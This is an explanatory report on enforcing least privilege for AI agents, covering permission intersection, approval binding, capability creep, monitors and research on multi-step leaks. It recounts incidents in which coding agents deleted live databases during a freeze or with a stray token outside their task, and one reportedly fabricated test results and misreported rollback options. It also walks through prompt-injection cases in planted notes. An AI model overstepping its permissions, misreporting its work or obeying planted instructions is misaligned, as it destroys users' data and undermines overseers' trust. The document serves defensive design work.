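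Intersection helps here only if another limit is narrower than the grant. If the mandate also allows "the shared folder", the spreadsheet is in both sets, so intersection doesn't exclude it. A mandate that lists only two other files would exclude it. A ceiling that bars payroll data wherever it is stored would also exclude it, if the spreadsheet is labelled correctly.

### Approvals that cover something else

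A reviewer reads a script called `cleanup.py`, sees that it deletes temporary files, and approves the command that runs it. Before the agent runs the command, someone edits the script so that it deletes the whole project, but the text of the command stays the same. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and the remedy is to bind the approval to the script's contents as well as its name.

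Network requests raise the same difficulty. Silverlock discusses DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a key. For each request, the key holder signs the web address and the method, such as "POST", but not the body. Many services receive every operation at one address and name the operation in the body. If an approval covers only the address, it can permit a deletion as well as a harmless change. Silverlock's design therefore freezes the complete request before checking it.

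### Relying on the agent's explanation

An agent asks for write access to a deployment repository and says that the build can't finish without it. The agent took this claim from an instruction that an attacker planted in a bug report. A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation can't discover this.

Silverlock argues that records used for enforcement can't depend solely on what a model reports, because text that influences the model's actions can also influence its reports. In this design, the software that issues credentials, checks requests and controls network traffic writes the log. The model can add its own account but can't replace those records. A reviewer could use the log to see which document the agent had opened just before it asked for access.

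### Why small approved changes add up

The losses above can occur with a single change. A long series of changes creates a further problem, even if reviewers carefully read and understand every diff. A capability diff compares a new version with the previous one, and once approved, the new version becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

Suppose an agent starts with 100 permissions, and each month someone proposes adding 5% to the current total. After *n* approvals it has

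100 × 1.05^n

permissions.

| Approved changes | Permissions held | Growth the reviewer sees | Growth since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 122 | 5% | 22% |
| 8 | 148 | 5% | 48% |
| 12 | 180 | 5% | 80% |

A rule that escalates any change above 10% would never apply to a series of smaller changes, even if they doubled the agent's permissions by the fifteenth change. A stricter threshold only slows the growth. If each change may add at most *k* permissions, *n* changes can still add *nk*, and *n* has no upper limit.

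A ceiling limits every version to the same set of permissions. If that set contains 120 permissions, the agent can never use more than 120, so the fourth change in the table can't take full effect. This holds whether the additions arrive in one large request or in fifty small ones.

The number of combinations grows faster than the number of permissions. An agent with 100 permissions has 4,950 pairs of them, while one with 180 has 16,110. Most pairs are harmless, but some are dangerous even when each permission looks reasonable by itself. An agent might gain access to customer records in March and permission to email outside addresses in September. The September diff would show only the email permission, and its reviewer may not know about the customer records.

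Growth of 80% isn't necessarily creep, because the agent's work may have grown as much. Reviewers could see the total growth by comparing each version with the one from a year earlier, although they could still approve it. A permission ceiling can also drift upward if its owner raises it whenever it blocks a change. This is less likely if a different team controls the ceiling.

### The Replit database

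Two widely reported deletions show how these controls might have worked. The agent's permissions did not grow gradually in either case, so the deletions are evidence about missing limits, not cumulative growth.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was testing the coding agent of Replit, a service that builds applications from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had been told repeatedly not to change anything.

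The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to write to the database, so a diff of the agent's permissions before and after the freeze began would have been empty. A check for newly added access would have flagged nothing, but someone who expected the freeze to remove write access could have seen from the empty diff that it had not.

Lemkin had, in effect, already reviewed the question when he decided that the agent should make no changes. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says that the agent did not ask for confirmation before the deletion. A compulsory prompt would have given Lemkin another chance to refuse, and he might well have done so, since he expected no changes. The failure was that his decision did not restrict the agent's permissions.

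A policy rule could have forbidden every write during the freeze without having to judge whether a particular command was dangerous.

Intersection would have had the same effect if the mandate had allowed only reading during the freeze. It would have helped less before the freeze because, according to SaaStr, Replit applications used a single database for both testing and live customer data. A mandate to develop the application would have had to allow writing to that database, and therefore to the live customer data.

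Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development database by default. Replit now documents that the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. The change replaces an instruction to the agent with an enforced limit. It also lets a mandate set different permissions for development and live data, which previously shared one database.

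The aftermath shows the danger of relying on an agent's account. The AI Incident Database records that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that it was impossible to roll back to an earlier saved version. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback despite the agent's advice and recovered the data.

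### The PocketOS volume

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account.

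The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every operation in its API. One request deleted the live database, which Crane says took nine seconds, and made its backups unavailable.

*AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. At first, the most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane confirmed that Railway later recovered the data, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

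Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Responding for Railway, Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit tokens to a workspace, a project or an environment. Abdelwahab conceded that the process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave the token more access than its work required.

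These narrower tokens limit where a token works, but apart from OAuth for third-party applications, Abdelwahab doesn't describe one that limits which operations it can perform. A token for managing the live service's domains would have had to reach the live project, so it might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane appears to be wrong that no scoping existed, but the complaint about operations seems valid.

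A capability diff of that day's changes would have been empty, because the token had had excess permissions since it was created. Comparing granted with used permissions could have revealed the excess earlier, because the token was meant for domains, not volumes. But someone would first have had to count the token as part of the agent's authority, and nobody had granted it to the agent, which had access to the file. Railway also had a feature that shows customers a diff of infrastructure changes before they take effect, but the agent's direct request bypassed it.

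A reviewer would have needed more information than the command contained to judge whether the deletion was safe. The command named the operation, `volumeDelete`, which should alarm most people, but identified the volume only by a string of characters. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A reviewer who knew that the task was in staging could easily have made the same guess. A prompt stating that the volume held live customer data would have given them a much better chance of catching the mistake.

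**A policy rule** would have prevented the deletion only if it had the right wording and was enforced in the right place. The agent quoted to Crane a rule against destructive git commands, which alter a project's saved history, but that rule was an instruction in the model's prompt and nothing enforced it. Even a policy engine enforcing that rule as written would have allowed the deletion, because deleting a volume isn't a git command. A rule at Railway that barred this token from deleting volumes would have stopped it.

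Permission intersection would have excluded the deletion through the mandate (M) or the ceiling (C). PocketOS was entitled to delete its own volumes (U), and the token allowed it (A). But a mandate for a routine staging task would not normally include deleting live storage, and a ceiling could bar every agent from doing so.

The agent, however, sent its request directly to Railway from a command line. A permission intersection computed only for the agent's listed tools would have missed it. Stopping the request would have required either Railway to apply the limits itself, or PocketOS to keep the token out of the agent's reach and send outgoing traffic through an enforcement point.

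Railway has since delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours so that customers can undo them, as its dashboard already did. The delay helps no matter which earlier control fails. It doesn't limit the agent's authority, and it wouldn't help against an agent that copied the data to someone else.

Both agents wrote what looked like confessions. Tom's Hardware quotes Replit's agent as writing that it had "panicked". These statements can help investigators find relevant facts, but a model writes them afterwards, when someone asks what went wrong. They aren't reliable evidence of the cause and shouldn't be the basis for choosing which permissions to change.

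### What people still have to decide

People have to choose the permission sets that a system intersects. Whether an agent may ever delete live data, for example, depends on what data the organisation could tolerate losing and how quickly it could recover. Security staff can consider both when they set the agent's maximum permissions, while no agent is waiting for an answer.

People are also better able to judge purpose. Suppose two salespeople each ask an agent to export the same customer list. One is preparing renewal letters, and the other is about to join a competitor. Both have access to the list, and both requests fit a template for customer mailings. A manager who knows that the second salesperson is leaving can tell the requests apart.

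Software will also enforce a limit that was entered incorrectly. If someone types $5,000 instead of $500, the engine will allow a $3,000 refund. An accountant who knows that refunds are rarely that large may notice and have the rule corrected.

Finally, rules need exceptions. During an outage, an agent may need server logs that its usual template leaves out, and refusing access could prolong the outage. A person can authorise a new task that includes those logs for one hour. Adding the logs to the usual template would also solve the immediate problem, but it would give every later run access to them.

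### Reserving approval for templates and high-risk actions

Silverlock proposes human review for two kinds of decision: whether to approve a new or changed task template, and whether to release a high-risk action that is already inside the task's computed limit. Each release specifies a fixed resource, scope and lifetime, and can't widen the limit. Routine actions inside the limit go ahead without a prompt, and the system refuses everything outside it.

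The reasoning draws on Windows User Account Control, which prompted people to confirm so many actions that they stopped paying attention. Silverlock calls an approval that people always grant "a ritual" that trains them to ignore the one prompt that matters.

Take Silverlock's nightly finance agent, which checks a payment processor's report against two ledgers, and suppose the organisation classes contacting the processor's support staff as high-risk:

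| What the agent tries to do | Is it within the agent's current limit? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read one of the two ledgers | Yes, and routine | Goes ahead without a prompt |
| Contact support before it has the report | Yes, but high-risk | A person decides |
| Contact support after it has the report | No, because the system has removed this permission | Refused, and nobody can restore it during the task |
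| Read the payroll records | No, it never was | Refused unless someone authorises a new task |

The third row comes from an attack that Silverlock describes. The report is protected data, so the system removes the agent's access to the processor and its support staff before releasing the report to the model. One ledger contains a planted note asking the agent to attach the full account history to a support case "for audit". The agent tries, and the system blocks it. If a person could approve the request, the attacker would need only a plausible reason, such as an audit.

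How much attention this saves depends on how many actions count as high-risk. Suppose an organisation has 20 templates, each runs 50 times a day, and each run takes 10 actions, for a total of 10,000 actions a day. If 1% are high-risk, people still face 100 prompts a day, enough to bring back the fatigue. At 0.1%, they face 10. The organisation therefore has to keep the high-risk class small, for example by removing dangerous operations from templates that don't need them.

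The proposal also makes each template decision more important, because one mistake affects every run. Nobody has shown that people judge templates better than they judge commands, although template reviewers would have the same advantages as policy reviewers, such as fewer decisions and more time for each.

If authorising a new task takes too long, teams may write broad templates to avoid doing it. The limit would then still be enforced but exclude very little.

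### International guidance on least privilege

In May 2026, researchers, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and came with guidance on managing agents, which lists least privilege as the first of its ten principles.

The guidance asks for an agent's access to be the minimum for its current task and to change as the task does. Any increase should require explicit authorisation, so an agent shouldn't inherit it from broad permissions set at deployment. It divides the work as follows:

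- Developers of agents tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity. They also build checks that run before each tool call, and limits on how often an agent can call tools.
- Organisations that deploy agents decide which out-of-scope actions need fresh authorisation, and they avoid giving agents excessive access to the computers they run on.
- Cloud providers supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

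The last two points apply to PocketOS, where the agent could read an unrelated file and send a request directly to Railway. Limiting either kind of access would have made the deletion harder, even if the token had kept its excessive permissions.

The guidance recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. It also suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is compatible with a fixed permission ceiling, because fewer prompts don't give the agent new permissions. Widening its permissions because of that record of reliability would be another source of creep, particularly if the record covers only routine work.

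The guidance describes its findings as exploratory and has no legal force. It finds that governments and companies increasingly recommend the same practices. This agreement makes the practices easier to adopt but doesn't show how well they work. The guidance also leaves retiring agents, including withdrawing their credentials, to future work.

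## What can enforced intersection not stop?

Permission intersection checks each action separately, regardless of what the agent did earlier, so an agent can stay within its permissions at every step and still produce a result that nobody authorised.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Chu's April 2026 survey calls this "semantic privilege escalation" and defines it for a sequence of calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. Each effect(aᵢ) is authorised on its own, but the combined effect

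effect(a₁ ∘ a₂ ∘ … ∘ aₙ)

exceeds what the person intended to authorise. The symbol ∘ joins the calls in order.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example. An agent has to check suppliers' invoices against the accounts, and its user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". One of the vendors' notes contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it at the second step:

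| Step | What the agent does | Does the intersection allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoices and the vendors' notes | Yes |
| 2 | Copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` | Yes |
| 3 | Sends `report.csv` to the auditor | Yes |

The third request specifies a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file. It is wrong because of how the agent built the file, but the request contains no record of that. Adding "totals only" to the mandate helps only if the enforcement point can determine where the file's contents came from.

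Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that checks each file against the user's restriction before an agent sends it. The monitor records the calls the agent actually makes and gives each new file the history of everything the agent read to create it. It then compares that history with the restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". When the system blocked actions labelled "violation" or "unknown", one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The monitor missed about one in nine violations.

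The researchers also tested whether people could catch such requests. Eighty volunteers each judged six legitimate and six violating requests on one of four screens. A third of the violations were visible in the request itself, and the rest depended on earlier steps.

| What the screen showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
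| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers clearly did better when they had more information. The last screen's advantage over the plain log is less certain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the violations.

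A rule about order is enough to stop some sequences of permitted actions. In a case study from *ToolGuardian* (2026), an agent may query a database and update a GitHub project, but the policy blocks the update if database records would flow into it.

Others need a running total, like the shared budgets for payments. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-30B on a calendar task where each disclosure was permitted but the user had consented to only a limited amount overall. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose reduced this only to 20. A guard that tracked the total prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 legitimate control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

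### A leak that no single run reveals

Pandey and colleagues also prove that no monitor that looks at one run at a time can detect every violation. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell people when its user is free, but what it offers must not depend on why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 if a busy period is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if the same period is a confidential interview. The user is free at both times, so either offer is acceptable by itself, and the leak can be detected only by comparing the two runs.

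The rule requires two runs to disclose the same thing if they match in everything the purpose authorises the agent to use. A single run can't break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. A monitor that sees only one run therefore can't flag it without risking a false alarm, however intelligent the monitor is.

Nine language models judged the assistant's actions one at a time, in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight detected the leak every time and the other did so in 17 trials. The leak may be rare in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no leaks in 80 trials, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

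An organisation can accept false alarms, compare runs afterwards, or monitor several runs together. It can also prevent the leak by generating the offer from free and busy times alone. Permission intersection can enforce this if the calendar service has a separate permission for those times, but the agent then loses any benefit from knowing what the meetings are.

### Approving for others and influencing them

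Sequences can also span several agents. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case with no attacker in which a deployed monitor of delegated authority missed harm done through an authorised action.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege does not account for two things about agents. First, an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access. Second, an agent's reach depends on which other agents it can influence.

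In one of Parisel's examples, an agent needs another agent's approval to access a release. The requester can't approve anything, but it can influence the decision on its own request because it writes to the queue of evidence that the approver reads. Each agent's permissions may look reasonable. The rule that delegated authority must narrow doesn't apply, because neither agent has delegated anything to the other.

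Parisel draws a graph of these influences. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The graph includes only links whose potential impact reaches a threshold set by the organisation. If A(v) is the set of actions assigned to agent v, the "effective autonomy" of agent u is

⋃ A(v), taken over u and every agent that u can reach in the graph.

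A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions that are too far apart in the organisation.
- Someone has explicitly approved every influence link in the graph.
- No agents are linked in a way that combines approval with access, or connects areas that policy keeps separate.

Distance depends on the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, and on how sensitive they are. Each step up the hierarchy multiplies the distance by four, and the result is then multiplied by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. One agent in the example can write audit evidence and read legal holds, and only the company as a whole contains both. Their distance is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875, above the example's limit of 0.5, so the agent fails the first condition even though it influences no one.

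The method checks a system's design but doesn't block actions at run time. The organisation repeats the check when permissions, resources or approval rules change. The method counts every action of each reachable agent, whether or not the influence could trigger it, so it will flag some harmless designs. However, it can find a dangerous connection before an agent uses it.

### Wide mandates, unguarded routes and refusals

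Enforced intersection can still leave an agent with too much access if the permission sets it combines are too broad, and Silverlock notes that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support tickets. It also does not cover routes that bypass the enforcement point, such as the stray token that the PocketOS agent found.

Finally, frequent refusals can lead people to weaken the control. Parkinson and colleagues expect users to approve broad increases in authority to get their work done. Some may switch the checks off entirely, as Claude Code users do when they start sessions with permission prompts disabled.

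### One agent for Alice and Bob

Silverlock describes an agent that serves a shared workspace. Alice is allowed to see revenue data, but Bob is not. The agent summarises a discussion for Alice using a source that only she can read, and then Bob asks it a question.

Enforced intersection stops the agent from opening the revenue data for Bob, but the agent doesn't need to open it again if the information is already in the model's context. A cached answer creates the same problem, since the agent can repeat to Bob what it worked out with Alice's access. In both cases, the agent makes no new request for the revenue data, so a check on data access can't prevent the disclosure.

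One remedy is to isolate users, with a separate run for each person and no shared context or cache. Alice and Bob then keep all their own access, but the agent can't use what it learned from one to help the other, even when the information isn't sensitive. The other remedy is a common minimum, in which the agent uses only the permissions that everyone present has:

U = U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ.

In the earlier example of a shared department agent, 20 users each needed 10 permissions and had 4 in common. A common minimum would limit the agent to those 4. If someone joined who had only 2 of them, the minimum would fall to 2 for everyone. Isolating the users would keep all 10 permissions for each of them, but require 20 separate contexts.

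Okta, which sells access-management software, gives a similar example from a paper by the OpenID Foundation. A chief financial officer's agent uses the officer's credentials in a group chat. A junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, and the agent's answer reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel. Okta recommends computing the common minimum of permissions before the agent retrieves anything, so that the salary never enters its context. The calculation has to include everyone who can read the reply, not just the person who asked, so it needs an up-to-date list of those people. Even then, someone who joins later may be able to read old replies.

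Silverlock suggests a more precise approach, in which every retrieved item and cached answer carries a label recording whose authority the agent used to obtain it. Software would check the labels against the current user's rights before the data enters the context and again before an answer leaves it. The labels are hard to keep accurate when a model combines several sources into one sentence. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does this from start to finish, and the Agent Access Model doesn't claim to. It covers tasks that run under one authority, fixed before they start.

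### How the Trust Ratchet removes permissions

Silverlock's Trust Ratchet makes later permissions depend on earlier actions. The organisation lists in advance which events count, such as reading protected data, and which permissions each event removes. If Eₖ is what the agent may do after k such events, then

E₀ ⊇ E₁ ⊇ E₂ ⊇ …,

so each set is the same as the one before it or smaller.

For the nightly finance agent, fetching the processor's report is such an event:

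| Permission | Before the agent fetches the report | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the processor's report | Yes | No |
| Contact the processor's support staff | Yes | No |
| Read the two ledgers | Yes | Yes |
| Post a fixed form of summary to the finance channel | Yes | Yes |

The order of events matters, because the agent may have several calls under way:

1. The software that runs the agent's tools receives the report but withholds it from the model.
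2. The system moves the task to its restricted state.
3. Every enforcement point switches to the new state, discards old decisions and confirms the change. The network layer closes or rechecks open connections.
4. Once all of them have confirmed, the model receives the report. If any confirmation is missing, the report stays blocked.

When the agent follows the planted note in one of the ledgers and tries to contact support, the tool software blocks the request. The network layer separately blocks direct connections to the same destination, so a bug in the tool software alone wouldn't let the data out.

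The agent still needs to report its results, and the report could also leak data. Trusted software therefore checks the result, stores it and gives the model only an identifier. The posting tool accepts that identifier and sends the stored result to the finance channel. The result can contain a status and numerical totals, but no free text.

Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination, an output form that allows too much, or a route outside the enforcement points.

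The ratchet is less precise than tracking a file's history. In the invoice example, it could remove the auditor as a destination once the agent had read the invoices, but then the agent couldn't send the totals either. A fixed form for the totals would solve this, but someone would have to build it in advance.

### Leasing authority against a budget

Parkinson and colleagues' "elastic least privilege" puts a price on the permissions that an agent leases on top of its baseline. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

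s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

with one term in the brackets for each leased permission:

- *w* is the permission's power. In the example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9.
- *h* starts at 1 and is higher for a request that follows other recent ones.
- *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

The forbidden combination consists of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel for sending information out or changing something outside. Parkinson and colleagues take it from Meta's "Agents Rule of Two". If φ is the fraction of the combination that the session already has, then

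s = 1/(1 − φ).

With one of the three properties, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The third would make the cost infinite, so the system refuses it however much budget remains, and this refusal is the ceiling.

In the worked example, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The session already involves untrusted input, because anyone can post an issue there. The agent leases read access to the code to find the fault. Six minutes later it also leases write access, and after another six minutes it releases both.

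| Minutes | Permissions leased | Cost per minute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Total | | | 93 |

The multiplier doubles to 3 because writing to a public repository opens an outward channel. The 1.22 reflects the recent request for read access.

If the agent had held both permissions from the start for 20 minutes, the total would have been 20 × 3 × (1 + 3) = 240 units. Releasing both after 12 minutes would have lowered it by 96 units, to 144. Reading before writing lowers it by another 51, so most of the reduction comes from early release.

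The system shows the model these tradeoffs so that it can choose a plan that gives up less, but it is an open question whether models would do so. Privilege labels and instructions helped only partly in the earlier tests of tool choice.

### Why the ceiling stops the leak and the budget doesn't

The second example is an attack. While summarising issues in another public repository, the agent reads a planted instruction to collect and publish the user's private code.

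| Minute | What the agent tries to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92–99 | Read one more private repository each minute | Allowed, as the total cost rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
| 96 | Open a proposed change in the public repository | Refused by the ceiling |
| 100 | Read a ninth private repository | The budget can't cover it, so the request goes to the owner |
| 110 | Keep the eight repositories | The budget runs out and all eight leases end |
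| 125 | Open a proposed change again | Refused by the ceiling |

At minute 96, the session already had untrusted input and sensitive data. A proposed change would have added a way to send data out, completing the forbidden combination.

The budget would not have stopped the proposed change. The example's parameters imply that more than 570 of the 600 units remained at that point, which would have been enough if there were no ceiling and the change used as many units as an ordinary write. The budget limits how much power an agent holds and for how long, but publishing private code takes only seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend the ceiling, or approval for each use, for anything that can't be undone.

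The refusal at minute 125 also depends on the system keeping the "sensitive data" property attached to the session after the leases end. This is needed because the agent no longer had access to the private repositories, but their contents could still be in the model's context. The agent can't clear the property by starting a new session, because only the owner can start one.

The budget did limit the attack in other ways. The agent had access to eight private repositories instead of all 48, for 11 to 18 minutes each. The owner received one conspicuous request for 22 private repositories while the agent was summarizing an issue, instead of 22 separate prompts. But an attacker could deliberately use up the budget to stop the agent from doing its real work.

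The ceiling depends on correct labels. If someone labels a tool as having no outward channel when it has one, the system will allow the forbidden combination. The system also can't follow data that the agent passes to an unrelated party.

### Legitimate work that both designs block

Neither design comes with a field evaluation. Silverlock describes a reference architecture, and Parkinson and colleagues call their figures the output of an illustrative simulation. The tests by Hossain and colleagues and by Pandey and colleagues support the idea of checking an action against what came before it. But they used different mechanisms on small sets of tasks, so they don't show how well the ratchet or the budget would work.

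Both designs would also refuse some legitimate actions. The finance agent is allowed to contact the processor's support staff about certain problems, but it is most likely to discover a problem after comparing the report with the ledgers. By then the ratchet has removed that permission. A new task that receives the protected report starts with the same restrictions unless an authorised process first lowers the data's classification.

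The combination ceiling prevents an agent from moving private code into a public project if it has also read public issues. Starting a new session doesn't help if the work still requires all three properties. In the invoice example, the agent reads outside notes and confidential invoices and then writes to an external auditor, so the ceiling would block the totals the user asked for as well as the raw rows.

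Parkinson and colleagues suggest two ways to allow such work. Trusted software can produce a cleaned version of the data for a separate session, or the owner can approve a single exception. The owner then has to judge whether the file contains only what it should. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study often got this judgment wrong, even when they could see the full history.
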